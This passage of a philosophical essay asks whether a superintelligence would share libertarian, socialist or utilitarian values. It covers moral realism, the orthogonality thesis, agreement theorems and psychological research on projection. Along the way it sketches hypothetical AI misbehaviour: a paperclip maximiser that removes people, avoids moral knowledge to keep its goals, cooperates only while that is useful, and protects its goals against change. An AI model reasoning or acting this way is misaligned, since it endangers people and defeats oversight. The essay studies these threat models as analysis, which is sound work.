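Psychopaths may be real amoralists, but they are awkward evidence for either side. Railton uses their cognitive deficits to suggest that moral and general learning go together. If those deficits affect their understanding of morality, psychopaths are poor examples of people who understand it perfectly and don't care.

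Müller and Cannon doubt that we can safely assume moral insight without moral motivation. They also ask whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. A machine with no motivation would presumably do nothing, but Dung's machine lacks only moral motivation and is still motivated to make paperclips.

Even a sincere moral motive might be too weak for the fifth step. Someone who finds a wallet can feel a real pull to return it and keep the money anyway. Suppose a machine comes to value each human life as much as a thousand paperclips. It would not kill anyone for the iron in their body, which would make only a handful of paperclips. But the land and energy that one person uses could make far more than a thousand, so the machine would still get rid of people, though it would feel some regret.

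### Widespread, accurate and motivating

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most of those with power in a society would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to bring it about. This is a broader question than whether one machine would be good. According to a note in MacAskill (2025), *Better Futures*, the collection that includes their essay, the society could be one run by AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume "reasonably good conditions", meaning that nothing, such as an early decision that binds all later generations, stops a well-motivated society from succeeding.

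The argument requires a motivation to promote the good, whatever the good turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor. If she simply wants to help the poor, she would carry on even if she learned that something else was better, so she lacks this motivation. She has it if she wants to do whatever is best, believes that this is helping the poor, and would change course if she found out she was wrong. By this standard, a machine that developers had trained to love liberty or equality would not qualify, even if that ideal turned out to be the right one, unless it was prepared to give the ideal up.

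Their main argument against expecting this kind of convergence covers both realism and anti-realism. If realism is true, they think the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange. If moral beliefs motivate people, people may avoid learning what is right, as they avoid lectures about how much to give to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate them, people may learn what is right and act as before. They allow that, on strong forms of realism, people could come to want the good just by reflecting on it.

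A paperclip maximiser that expected moral knowledge to change its goals would have a reason to avoid acquiring it. It might acquire it anyway, because predicting human behaviour requires a good grasp of what people think is right and why.

If anti-realism is true, there is no moral truth for different thinkers to converge on. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Thinkers also have to choose how to reflect. One may trust strong intuitions about particular cases while another gives them up for a simpler theory, and neither has to make a factual or logical mistake.

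The essay concludes that widespread, accurate and motivating convergence "looks unlikely". In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Will MacAskill calls it "pretty unlikely", and neither text gives it a percentage. Both texts include a figure of 5–10%, which is MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be on average if humanity survives, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. An average of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a 93% chance of a worthless one, or a guaranteed future that is 7% as good as the best. MacAskill thinks a near-best future is more likely to come from trade and compromise between groups with different values than from widespread agreement.

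He and Moorhouse leave open the possibility of convergence. They compare three scenarios: hardly any minds would converge, humans would converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens, or a fairly large share of humans, AIs and aliens would all converge. They find the second the least plausible, because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to exactly the same view. Something about the world itself would have to make humans converge, and it could make AIs converge too. They recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence is possible, chiefly because altruistic work could achieve more if it is, though this is not evidence that it is possible.

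### Which moral truth?

If all five steps hold, a superintelligence would act on the moral truth, but the steps don't establish what that truth is. A slaveholder in 1750 could have accepted all five and expected a superintelligence to defend slavery.

The moral truth could also be unwelcome. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that humanity's extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this view. Like Pearce, Häggström raises the possibility that a superintelligence devoted to maximising pleasure would replace people with utilitronium. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and utilitronium fills the other galaxies. Häggström points out that people could choose this only if the Tall Order failed in part, because otherwise the machine would have to do what was morally best.

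Moral knowledge would also leave many economic questions open. A libertarian and a socialist could both accept, as a moral truth, that everyone's welfare matters equally and still disagree about whether markets or planning make people better off. Häggström notes that some options might be tied under an objective morality, and two economic systems could be among them. A moral truth alone seems even less likely to establish that a machine should save in Bitcoin.

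Some invented numbers illustrate how much the missing premise matters. Suppose a libertarian gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. All five then have about a 33% chance of being true. If she is also 60% confident in the missing premise, that libertarianism is the moral truth, whether or not the steps hold, the argument gives her forecast a probability of about 20%. A socialist who is equally confident in the steps and in socialism gets 20% for the opposite forecast. They hold the same views about superintelligence itself, and each would have to defend the 60% with arguments about property, freedom and fairness that predate the idea of building one.

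## The orthogonality thesis and what intelligence can settle

The argument from moral truth fails if a mind can be extremely intelligent and still want something else, as Bostrom claims in his orthogonality thesis. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", like the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. He holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

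### Why almost any pairing seems possible

Bostrom's central argument is that planning works the same way whatever the goal. A planner predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one that produces the most of what it wants. Replacing "cures for cancer" with "digits of pi" changes which action it picks, but not the method.

His argument draws support from Hume's view of motivation but doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, an intelligent agent could have a stronger competing desire, never acquire those beliefs, or be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

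Bostrom also points to the size of the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. This is weaker evidence by itself. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article, considers the objection that the same reasoning would also allow a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But a machine that got its sums wrong would order the wrong number of parts whatever it was building, whereas wanting paperclips doesn't make a machine worse at arithmetic or science.

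In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to show that an agent could pursue any goal. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that collects as much of a reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. AIXI can't exist, because no computer could carry out its calculations. So Armstrong imagines a similar super-agent that wants paperclips and must design an AI that could exist in our world and would also want them. The super-agent would find the most effective design that physics allows. It couldn't exist either, but Armstrong only has to show that the AI it designs could.

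Someone who rejects the thesis has to say that, for some goal, the super-agent would fail, and so would a human society with a million years and enormous resources to build an AI with that goal. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, but he notes that they all follow from one claim, that no efficient agent with the goal can exist. A Kantian who already believes this about immoral goals may not mind accepting the rest. Human societies have pursued terrible goals with great skill, so the hardest consequence to accept is that a rich and determined society could not pursue the goal effectively itself.

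Armstrong also describes a machine people might build that combines an employer and an employee. A simple part would measure progress towards a goal, and an intelligent part would work for the reward. People already work hard for goals they don't share. For example, a libertarian can run a state railway well for the salary.

Another of his designs uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A human-level AI that wants paperclips could ask the oracle about each of its plans and choose the best one. Together they would act much like a superintelligence that wants paperclips, though they might miss plans the human-level AI never thought to ask about. Anyone who thinks such a pair is impossible has to explain why nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results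 of its own actions.

Armstrong admits that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that are too complex for the agent to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He also excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence, because an agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. This second exception could apply to at least one political view, that no superintelligence should exist. A superintelligence that held this view would want to shut itself down, though it might first stop anyone from building another.

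Stuart Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the orthogonality thesis. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. "Convergence" is the claim that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. Forecasts of a libertarian or socialist machine need something like convergence. Proving that nobody could build a paperclip maximiser would establish only incompleteness, and both libertarian and socialist machines would still be possible.

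### Possible, easy or likely

People use the thesis to support three claims: that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals, that every combination is about as easy to build as any other, and that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the AIs people actually make. The arguments above strongly support only the first. If it is true, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it must favour free markets, but most superintelligences, or the first one, might still favour them.

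Arbital defends a strong form of the thesis, in which an agent that pursues a goal is "as tractable as the goal". If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A machine that simply wanted paperclips shouldn't have any either, and it wouldn't need a twisted or defective mind.

This argument concerns how difficult thinking would be for the machine, which is a separate question from how difficult it would be for engineers to give the machine a particular goal. Bostrom says explicitly that his thesis doesn't imply that engineers would find this easy, and he thinks a machine that calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. If every goal were equally easy to install, engineering would give no ideology an advantage. Even if simple goals are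 easier to install, libertarians and socialists gain little, because coercion and exploitation are much harder to define than pi.

According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that only some goals could remain stable in powerful AIs that reflect on themselves. The unstable goals might include human-friendly ones. This would limit the orthogonality thesis, but none of the forecasters would welcome it.

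Whether intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in real AIs is an empirical question, and thought experiments about AIXI can't establish that they are. Manufacturers can paint any car any colour, but if people who buy fast cars like red, many fast cars will be red. Similarly, if the richest AI companies all train their models to be politically cautious, the most capable models will tend to be cautious, whether or not intelligence leads to caution. Armstrong expects the first human-level AIs to come from a specific team with specific aims, and he treats the thesis mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. If there were no correlation at all, an AI's intelligence would be no evidence about its politics, and even a cautious convergence claim would be false.

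### Can values stay fixed while beliefs change?

William Gillis, who wrote about the "superintelligent Stalin", thinks the thesis underestimates how much a mind changes as it learns. His argument in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) starts from what AI researchers call an ontological crisis, in which a mind's picture of the world changes so much that it is no longer clear how its old goals apply. For example, someone who has devoted their life to saving souls might come to believe that souls don't exist.

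Most people get through such crises, and Gillis thinks they can because their values are loose rather than one fixed list of goals. Different circuits in the brain handle different situations, so the person who makes coffee in the morning is not quite the person who goes for a walk in the evening. People also imagine other people's perspectives and keep parts of them. When they discover something shocking, all these versions of the person try to make sense of it. Some cope better than others, and the person's values shift as the versions merge again.

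If this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, any mind that can do original science must be open to changes in its values. A machine that rigidly kept its goal of making paperclips couldn't do the radical rethinking needed to understand people or exploit an unexpected discovery, so people would probably notice it growing and be able to destroy it. One capable of that rethinking might soon want something other than paperclips. In his later review of Bostrom's book, Gillis writes that such minds cannot "wall off their values".

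Bostrom, Häggström and Dung all give the usual reply, which is that an intelligent agent would protect its goals because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops having them. In Arbital's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die.

This argument shows that a machine would want to keep its goals, but not that it could. In Gillis's story, the machine's values change as a side effect of understanding the world better, without anyone offering it a choice like the pill. It may be unable to gain that understanding without its values changing.

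One answer to Gillis is that the machine could translate its goal into its new picture of the world, a possibility Bostrom mentions in a note. This seems easy for paperclips, since a paperclip was still a piece of bent wire after physicists discovered that solid metal is mostly empty space. It is harder for political ideals. Suppose a machine wants everyone to control their own property and then discovers how to copy people. If a woman who owns a house becomes two women with the same memories, do they each own half, or does only the original own it? The machine's old goal may not settle this, and no further facts about copying will. Gillis's argument is therefore more convincing for goals like liberty and equality than for paperclips.

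Another possible answer is Armstrong's pair of machines, in which the oracle could do the science while a separate part held the goal. Gillis could object that this part must still understand the oracle's answers, which may describe the world in unfamiliar terms. Researchers have also designed idealised agents that keep their goals while rewriting themselves. But according to Arbital, the latest designs as of early 2017 needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If the time were 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>, going from *n* = 5 to *n* = 6 would multiply it by more than four billion. Whether an efficient machine could do original science with fixed goals therefore remains an open question. Gillis's evidence comes from human brains, and evolution may have found only one of several ways to survive an ontological crisis.

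Even if values have to change, they may not all change in the same direction. Gillis suggests that minds might be drawn towards keeping as many options open as possible, but in his review he calls the values of much smarter people "fundamentally an open question". A machine that counted only its own options could increase them by taking away other people's, which would not be anarchism. Armstrong raises a similar problem for convergence in general. If superintelligences won't end up with the goals their designers aimed for, accidents might give them widely different goals.

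### Agreement about facts

The case that greater intelligence leads to convergence is stronger for an ideology's factual beliefs than for its other parts, and two theorems about probability help explain why.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

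Suppose two superintelligent economists, Ada and Ben, both think there is a 50% chance that planning would work better than markets in a certain industry. Each then reads a different study, and both know that any such study has an 80% chance of being right. Ada's study favours planning, so she moves to 80%, while Ben's favours markets, so he moves to 20%. When they tell each other these numbers, Ada can work out what Ben's study found, because only a study favouring markets would have moved him to 20%, and Ben can work out her study's finding in the same way. The studies cancel out, and both return to 50%.

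The two economists are combining their evidence, not just averaging their estimates. If both studies had favoured planning, each economist would have announced 80%, and both would then have moved to about 94%. Cowen and Hanson explain, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof besides a shared prior. It has to be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that they update it by the standard rule of probability, that they update only on true claims, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these can allow people with the same prior to keep disagreeing. For example, Ada may suspect that Ben started at 6% instead of 50%. If he is now at 20%, she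 can't tell whether he read a study in favour of planning that raised his estimate from 6% or one against it that lowered his estimate from 50%.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people with different but compatible priors see the same evidence, both can be sure that their forecasts of the whole future will eventually merge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain that compatible priors "agree on what events are possible".

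QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, uses two people who watch the same coin. One starts by giving heads a probability of 0.11, as if they had already seen one head and eight tails. The other starts at 0.89, as if they had seen eight heads and one tail. After *n* tosses with *k* heads, their forecasts for the next toss are:

(1 + *k*) / (9 + *n*) and (8 + *k*) / (9 + *n*)

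The gap is 7 / (*n* + 9), however the coin lands. It starts at 0.78 and falls to 0.10 after 61 tosses and 0.01 after 691. Forecasts of the whole future merge more slowly. In one simulation with a coin that favours heads, they were still 0.23 apart after 600 tosses, on a scale where 1 is complete disagreement. (For a coin with one fixed bias, a related theorem guarantees the merging.)

Economic history provides less evidence than a coin that can be tossed repeatedly. If it offers only five good comparisons between planning and markets, two observers who started this far apart would still differ by 0.5. A superintelligence might run better experiments or learn more from each case, which is a reason to expect more agreement.

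No amount of evidence will bring two people to agree if their priors are incompatible. QuantEcon describes one person who is certain that the probability of heads is 0.30 and another who is certain that it is 0.75. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, but neither ever changes their forecast, so the forecasts always differ by 0.45. A socialist and a libertarian who were this certain about planning would never agree about it, however intelligent they were.

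Shared evidence can even make reasonable people disagree more. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, describes two experts forecasting an election, who both reason perfectly from different starting beliefs. The first expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the second gives it 58%. They then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert considers the first party's candidate weak and lowers the party's chance to 33%. The second considers the same candidate the strongest of all and raises the party's chance to 67%.

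So open-minded superintelligences with plenty of shared evidence would probably agree about many economic facts, such as how a rent cap affects the supply of housing. But neither theorem gives forecasters any reason to expect that the machines will agree with them.

### Agreement about means

Bostrom expects agents with a wide range of final goals to pursue the same instrumental goals, because these would help them in a wide range of situations. The instrumental goals are survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might seek more resources. After making the paperclips, it could use those resources to keep checking the count, as long as it had no better use for them.

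These means are not useful to everyone. Once a young sea squirt attaches itself to a rock, it digests part of its brain because it no longer needs to find its way around. Efficient technology can also harm some people. Bostrom points out that mechanised looms produced cloth more cheaply, but handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them. A superintelligence could likewise agree that markets are efficient and still oppose them if they worked against its goals. Bitcoin's usefulness to it would also depend on its circumstances.

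An agent can want resources without respecting other people's property, just as a burglar can want a good lock on their own front door. Bostrom imagines a machine that works peacefully with humans because this helps it calculate digits of pi. If it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Armstrong similarly argues that an AI would stop cooperating once cooperation was no longer useful to it. Thompson's paperclip maker likewise restrains itself only while restraint gets it more zinc.

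One of Bostrom's exceptions to goal preservation gives libertarians something closer to respect. An agent might lose good deals if others didn't trust it to keep its promises, so it could make keeping them a final goal and let others inspect its workings to confirm this. It would then honour a contract even when breaking it would serve its other goals better. But it would have a reason to change itself this way only if it needed the other side's cooperation, and it would have no obligation to anyone it hadn't made a promise to. It could also promise to share everything equally, so socialists can use this argument as well as libertarians can.

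### Why agreement stops at final values

Under expected utility theory, which Harsanyi also used, the value to an agent of an action *a* with two possible outcomes is:

*EU*(*a*) = *P*(*o*<sub>1</sub> | *a*) *U*(*o*<sub>1</sub>) + *P*(*o*<sub>2</sub> | *a*) *U*(*o*<sub>2</sub>)

*P* is how likely the agent thinks each outcome is if it takes the action, and *U* is how much the agent wants that outcome. Aumann's theorem and the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins are about *P* and place no limit on *U*, so two agents can agree on every probability and still want opposite things. The two people watching the coin may now agree that it lands heads 65% of the time, but if one has bet on heads and the other on tails, they will hope for different results at every toss.

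Arbital illustrates the difference between beliefs and desires with a mind that believes the sky is green. This mind has a reason to look at the sky and change its belief if the sky turns out to be blue. A desire for paperclips doesn't give a mind a similar reason to look at something and then want fewer paperclips.

A moral realist could object that "liberty matters more than equality" is also a claim that can be true or false, so people can give it a probability. Suppose one person gives it 90% and another 10%. When they see new evidence, each should update by this rule:

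new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A bad harvest or an election result seems equally likely whether or not liberty matters more than equality. The fraction is then 1, so the two people stay at 90% and 10%. They could come to agree about everything that will ever happen and still disagree about whether liberty matters more.

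The realist's best answer is that moral intuitions are evidence, because people are more likely to find a moral claim obvious if it is true. But the two people would then have to agree on how much more likely, and Kahane disagrees with de Lazari-Radek and Singer about this when they discuss evolution. Even if the two people came to share a moral belief, it might not motivate them, as the example of the amoralist shows.

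### Sorting four claims

The table divides one claim from each of four ideologies into these parts. Greater intelligence could settle much of the factual column. Answers in the means column depend on the machine's goals and situation. The questions in the last column would remain even if everyone agreed about the other two.

| Claim | Facts | Means | Final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard money: savings belong in money with a fixed supply | How well does such money keep its purchasing power? | Does the machine fear seizure more than a sudden fall in price? | Should governments be able to help debtors at savers' expense? |
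| Libertarianism: the state should not take people's property | How do taxes affect output? | Does the machine gain more by trading or by taking? | Is taking property wrong even when it does more good than harm? |
| Socialism: the public should own the factories | How much could a planned economy produce? | Would public ownership help or hinder the machine? | How much output is equality worth? |
| Utilitarianism: the best action produces the most total well-being | Which actions make people better off? | Does the machine need happy people to cooperate with it? | Can small gains for many people outweigh a terrible loss for one? |

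The hard-money argument depends most on the first two columns, so evidence could do a lot to confirm or refute its forecast that machines will save in Bitcoin. The utilitarian claim belongs almost entirely in the last column, because a machine could know exactly how to make everyone happy without having that as a goal.

Some people would draw the boundaries differently. Moral realists think the questions in the last column have true answers, as those in the first do. Gillis thinks means tend to turn into ends, so a machine that respected property for years because doing so served its other goals might come to value property for its own sake. The same process might lead a machine that ran a planned economy for years to value planning for its own sake.

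## Whether these forecasts are projection

Libertarians, socialists and utilitarians have all described a superintelligence that shares their values, although intelligence alone doesn't seem to settle which values to have. They may be projecting, which means attributing their own beliefs or attitudes to another mind without adequate evidence.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that technology billionaires fear a machine that will stop at nothing because that is how they run their own companies, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that stories of robots seizing power "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He finds it telling that few technologists imagine an AI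 that solves problems well and has no wish to dominate anyone.

Chiang and Pinker both use projection to explain fears of AI. The charge of projection fits hopeful forecasts at least as well, because a libertarian who predicts a libertarian machine is attributing his own opinions to it, and he is proud of those opinions.

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, instead accuses executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk of issuing warnings that are "politics masked as predictions" and help the people building AI gain money and influence. Someone could make such a prediction for gain without believing it, and then it wouldn't be projection. Hayes's financial interest in Bitcoin raises the same suspicion.

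Projection can't explain every forecast. Caplan is a libertarian who doesn't expect AIs to be libertarians, and Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence won't care about anything he values.

### How it could happen

People often predict what someone else will do by imagining themselves in that person's place. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that this works best when the other mind is similar to one's own. It gives the example of old pulp magazine covers that show insect-like aliens carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators probably had no theory of why a giant insect would want a woman. They imagined looking at her through the alien's eyes, and she still looked attractive to them.

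A libertarian who imagines being a superintelligence and reading the tax code could make the same mistake. Taxes still look like theft to the libertarian, who concludes that any clear-sighted mind would see theft, without noticing that the moral reaction is their own. A socialist who imagines reading a sweatshop's accounts could make this mistake about exploitation.

The supplement calls this error anthropomorphism. It also warns against "mechanomorphism", or expecting an AI to behave like a stereotyped machine. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said no machine would ever beat him, and that real intelligence included intuition and imagination. The computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997. It had no intuition, but it searched so many moves that some of its choices looked inspired.

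Either error could produce a political forecast. The supplement rejects the forecast that AIs will turn on humanity because they resent working without pay, since it assumes they have human feelings about fairness. A socialist might find that forecast especially natural. Someone might also expect a superintelligence to be a utilitarian because utilitarians and machines both calculate. That would be mechanomorphism but not necessarily projection, since a person who dislikes utilitarianism could make the same mistake.

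### Gods that agree with their believers

The closest evidence is about other minds that people consider much wiser than their own. *The faces of God in America* quotes the ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who thought that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses. In *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, Epley, Converse, Delbosc and colleagues (2009) tested whether believers similarly attribute their own opinions to God.

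In the first four of seven studies described in *Creating God in one's own image* (Yong 2009), researchers asked people for their own views on social and ethical issues, such as abortion, the death penalty and the Iraq War, and for their estimates of God's views and other people's. Those other people were the average American, George Bush, whose positions were well known, and Bill Gates, whose positions were not. The samples included commuters at a Boston station, university students and 1,000 adults from a nationally representative database. In every sample, people's own views matched their estimates of God's views more closely than their estimates of anyone else's.

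Believers might take their opinions from what they think God wants. To test this, Epley's team tried to change 145 volunteers' opinions about affirmative action. Some read a strong argument for it and a weak one against it, and others read a weak argument for it and a strong one against it. Those who read the strong argument for affirmative action supported it more and were more likely to think that God supported it.

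In another study, 59 people wrote and performed a speech about the death penalty that either matched or opposed their own view. Their opinions moved towards the position they had argued, and so did their estimates of God's opinion, but their estimates of other people's opinions did not.

Seventeen people answered similar questions in a brain scanner. A region associated with thinking about oneself was about as active when they considered God's views as when they considered their own, but less active when they considered the average American's.

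Nearly all the volunteers were American Christians, so believers elsewhere may differ. According to the University of Chicago's announcement of the study, people may still use their beliefs about God as a guide when unsure of their own opinion.

Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, studied a figure whose teachings people can read. They asked American Christians to place their own political views on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative), and then to place the views Jesus would hold if he were alive today. The averages for 213 liberals and 261 conservatives were:

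| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views | 20.75 | 77.09 | 56.34 |
| Views attributed to Jesus | 26.98 | 72.82 | 45.84 |

The gap between the two groups' views of Jesus's politics was about four-fifths as large as the gap between their own political views. The correlation between people's own views and those they attributed to Jesus was 0.70, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

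Conservatives and liberals both saw some differences between Jesus's views and their own. Conservatives thought he would be more willing than they were to tax the rich, and liberals thought he would be stricter than they were about abortion. But the groups differed about which of his teachings mattered most. About 41% of liberals put caring for the less fortunate above personal morality, and 9% did the reverse. Among conservatives, the figures were 14% and 21%. Someone forecasting a superintelligence's politics could likewise admit that it would reject a policy they favor, but decide that the policy was unimportant.

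This survey can't show that people's politics shaped their picture of Jesus. As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, some people may have taken their politics from their religion, and their families or communities may have influenced both.

According to Yong, Epley thinks that uncertainty about God's views leads believers to rely more on their own. If so, forecasts about a superintelligence may depend just as heavily on the forecaster's opinions, since people know even less about a superintelligence than about God. Nobody has met one or read its teachings. But people also have ideas about machines, which could lead them to different forecasts.

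### When using oneself as evidence makes sense

Ross, Greene and House (1977) studied a more general version of this tendency in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In four studies, they found that people tend to see their own responses as relatively common. Suppose half of a town wants a new tram line. Supporters guess that 60% of the town wants it, while opponents guess 45%. This 15-point gap is a false consensus effect, even though the opponents correctly see that many people disagree with them.

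People in those studies also thought that a response like their own revealed little about someone's personality, while a different response revealed more. A libertarian may therefore see a socialist's forecast as a sign of character and his own as a plain reading of the facts. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* calls the effect reliable across 115 hypothesis tests.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that some projection is good reasoning. Each person belongs to the population they are judging, so their own opinion is evidence about it. People who have no idea how common a view is, and who treat every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, should expect 50% of people to hold it before they consider their own opinion. By Bayes' rule, those who hold the view should then expect two-thirds of people to hold it, and those who don't should expect one-third. The two groups' estimates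 differ by 33 points even though both have reasoned correctly.

This gap should shrink quickly as people learn what others think. In the same example, it should be 1 / (*n* + 3) once they know the views of *n* other people, or about four percentage points when *n* is 20.

Only part of the false consensus effect is sensible. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement asked people to estimate how many others would agree with statements from a personality questionnaire. Participants gave too much weight to their own answers, even after the researchers had explained the bias and given them feedback on the true figures. The bias also remained when participants knew that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer.

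Dawes's defence works less well for a superintelligence. One person's opinion is evidence of other people's opinions because they are all human, but no forecaster is a superintelligence. An AI that learned from human writing might well have some human opinions, but even then the range of human opinion would be a better guide to its views than one forecaster's own.

### Expecting a clever machine to be good

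People may also project their politics because they expect intelligence to bring goodness. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett investigated this expectation in nine studies with 3,895 participants.

In the five main studies, British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some studies compared a very intelligent version with a very unintelligent one. In others, a scientific breakthrough raised Tom's or OmegaAI's intelligence from very low to superhuman. The last three studies defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

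Those three studies also separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence included understanding moral norms and predicting whether an action would have good or bad results. Motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

Participants expected greater intelligence to improve both competence and moral motivation. In one study of 362 people, ratings of OmegaAI's moral motivation rose after the breakthrough by 1.07 standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary, while Tom's rose by 0.56. In the last study, 365 people directly estimated how much the breakthrough would change Tom or OmegaAI. For OmegaAI, the average expected increase was 1.25 standard deviations for competence and 0.92 for motivation. Participants also expected the AI to become more trustworthy and more dangerous.

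Many participants therefore assumed that an agent that understands morality will care about it, which the amoralist calls into question. They may have had a reason that has nothing to do with intelligence, since Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable AI models tend to fit human moral judgements better, largely because developers train them to. The stories about a breakthrough also began with a very unintelligent agent, which might be unable to care about fairness at all. Someone could expect greater intelligence to make that agent kinder up to a point, without expecting every further gain to do so.

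These studies asked about morality, not politics, but people can mean different things by a "fair" machine. A socialist may imagine one that shares wealth equally, and a libertarian one that respects property rights. If both expect a superintelligence to be fair, each may expect it to agree with them.

None of the studies described here tested whether these forecasts are projection. Researchers could adapt Epley's method by asking people for their own views on public ownership and for their estimates of what a superintelligence and an average person would think. They would then use arguments to change people's own views, and see whether the estimates for the superintelligence changed more than the estimates for the average person.

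### Where a belief comes from

Even if such a study found strong projection, the forecasts could still be true. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, shows how easy it is to invent this kind of explanation, even for things that are real. In its invented examples, famous physicists imagined black holes, which suck in everything around them, because physicists themselves attract money that could have gone to the arts. Nuclear physicists imagined chain reactions because they lived through a series of events that led from a laboratory to the atomic bomb.

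Alexander, a psychiatrist, also warns about amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children. They decide that she is the one who hates them, and are then shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children.

He adds that the worry about AI came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later. Some of his commenters thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly criticising capitalism.

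Someone could also accuse Pinker of projection, by saying that a peaceable professor naturally imagines a peaceable machine. This would be no better as an argument, and neither accusation affects Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence, which doesn't assume any desire to dominate.

### Why believers should expect agreement

Someone who believes a claim also has a good reason to expect a superintelligence to agree. They think the claim is true, and a better-informed judge is more likely to recognise what is true.

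A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it. Experts are calibrated if the claims they call 70% likely are true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose Maria has a credence of 70% that markets make people better off than planning does. She thinks a superintelligence would be a calibrated expert on the question and would know everything she knows. She should then expect its credence to be, on average, also 70%.

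In the simplest case, she expects it to find out the answer for certain. She should give a 70% chance to its ending up at 100% and a 30% chance to its ending up at 0%:

0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%

Perhaps she thinks it will still be unsure, and will end up at either 90% or 40%. She should then give a 60% chance to the higher figure and a 40% chance to the lower one:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

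If her average came to 85%, she would expect the expert she trusts to be more confident than she is, so she should already have raised her own credence to 85%. In general, her credence should equal the sum, over every credence *q* the expert might reach, of *q* multiplied by the probability that the expert reaches it.

An advocate who expects a superintelligence to agree with them may therefore be reasoning consistently rather than projecting. Some of Epley's results have a similar explanation. Believers think God knows everything, so after reading a convincing argument for affirmative action, they should think God is more likely to support it. They have less reason to change their estimate of the average American's view, because the average American hasn't read the argument. The results from the death penalty speeches are harder to explain this way. Writing a speech may turn up good arguments,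 but having argued for one side at a researcher's request is usually a poor reason to change one's mind about what God thinks.

The same rule limits how confident Maria can be. If she expects the superintelligence to discover the truth, she should put the chance that it will agree with her at 70%, not 95%. She could be more confident that it will lean towards markets only if she expects it to remain uncertain. For example, if she expected it to learn nothing new, she could be sure that it would stay at 70%. She also can't use its expected agreement as further evidence for markets, because she derived that expectation from her own credence.

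All of this assumes that Maria trusts the machine's judgement. That is reasonable if the question is how much a planned economy would produce. If the question is whether taking property is wrong, she also has to accept moral realism and expect a superintelligence to find the moral truth.

### Four forecasts at 90% confidence

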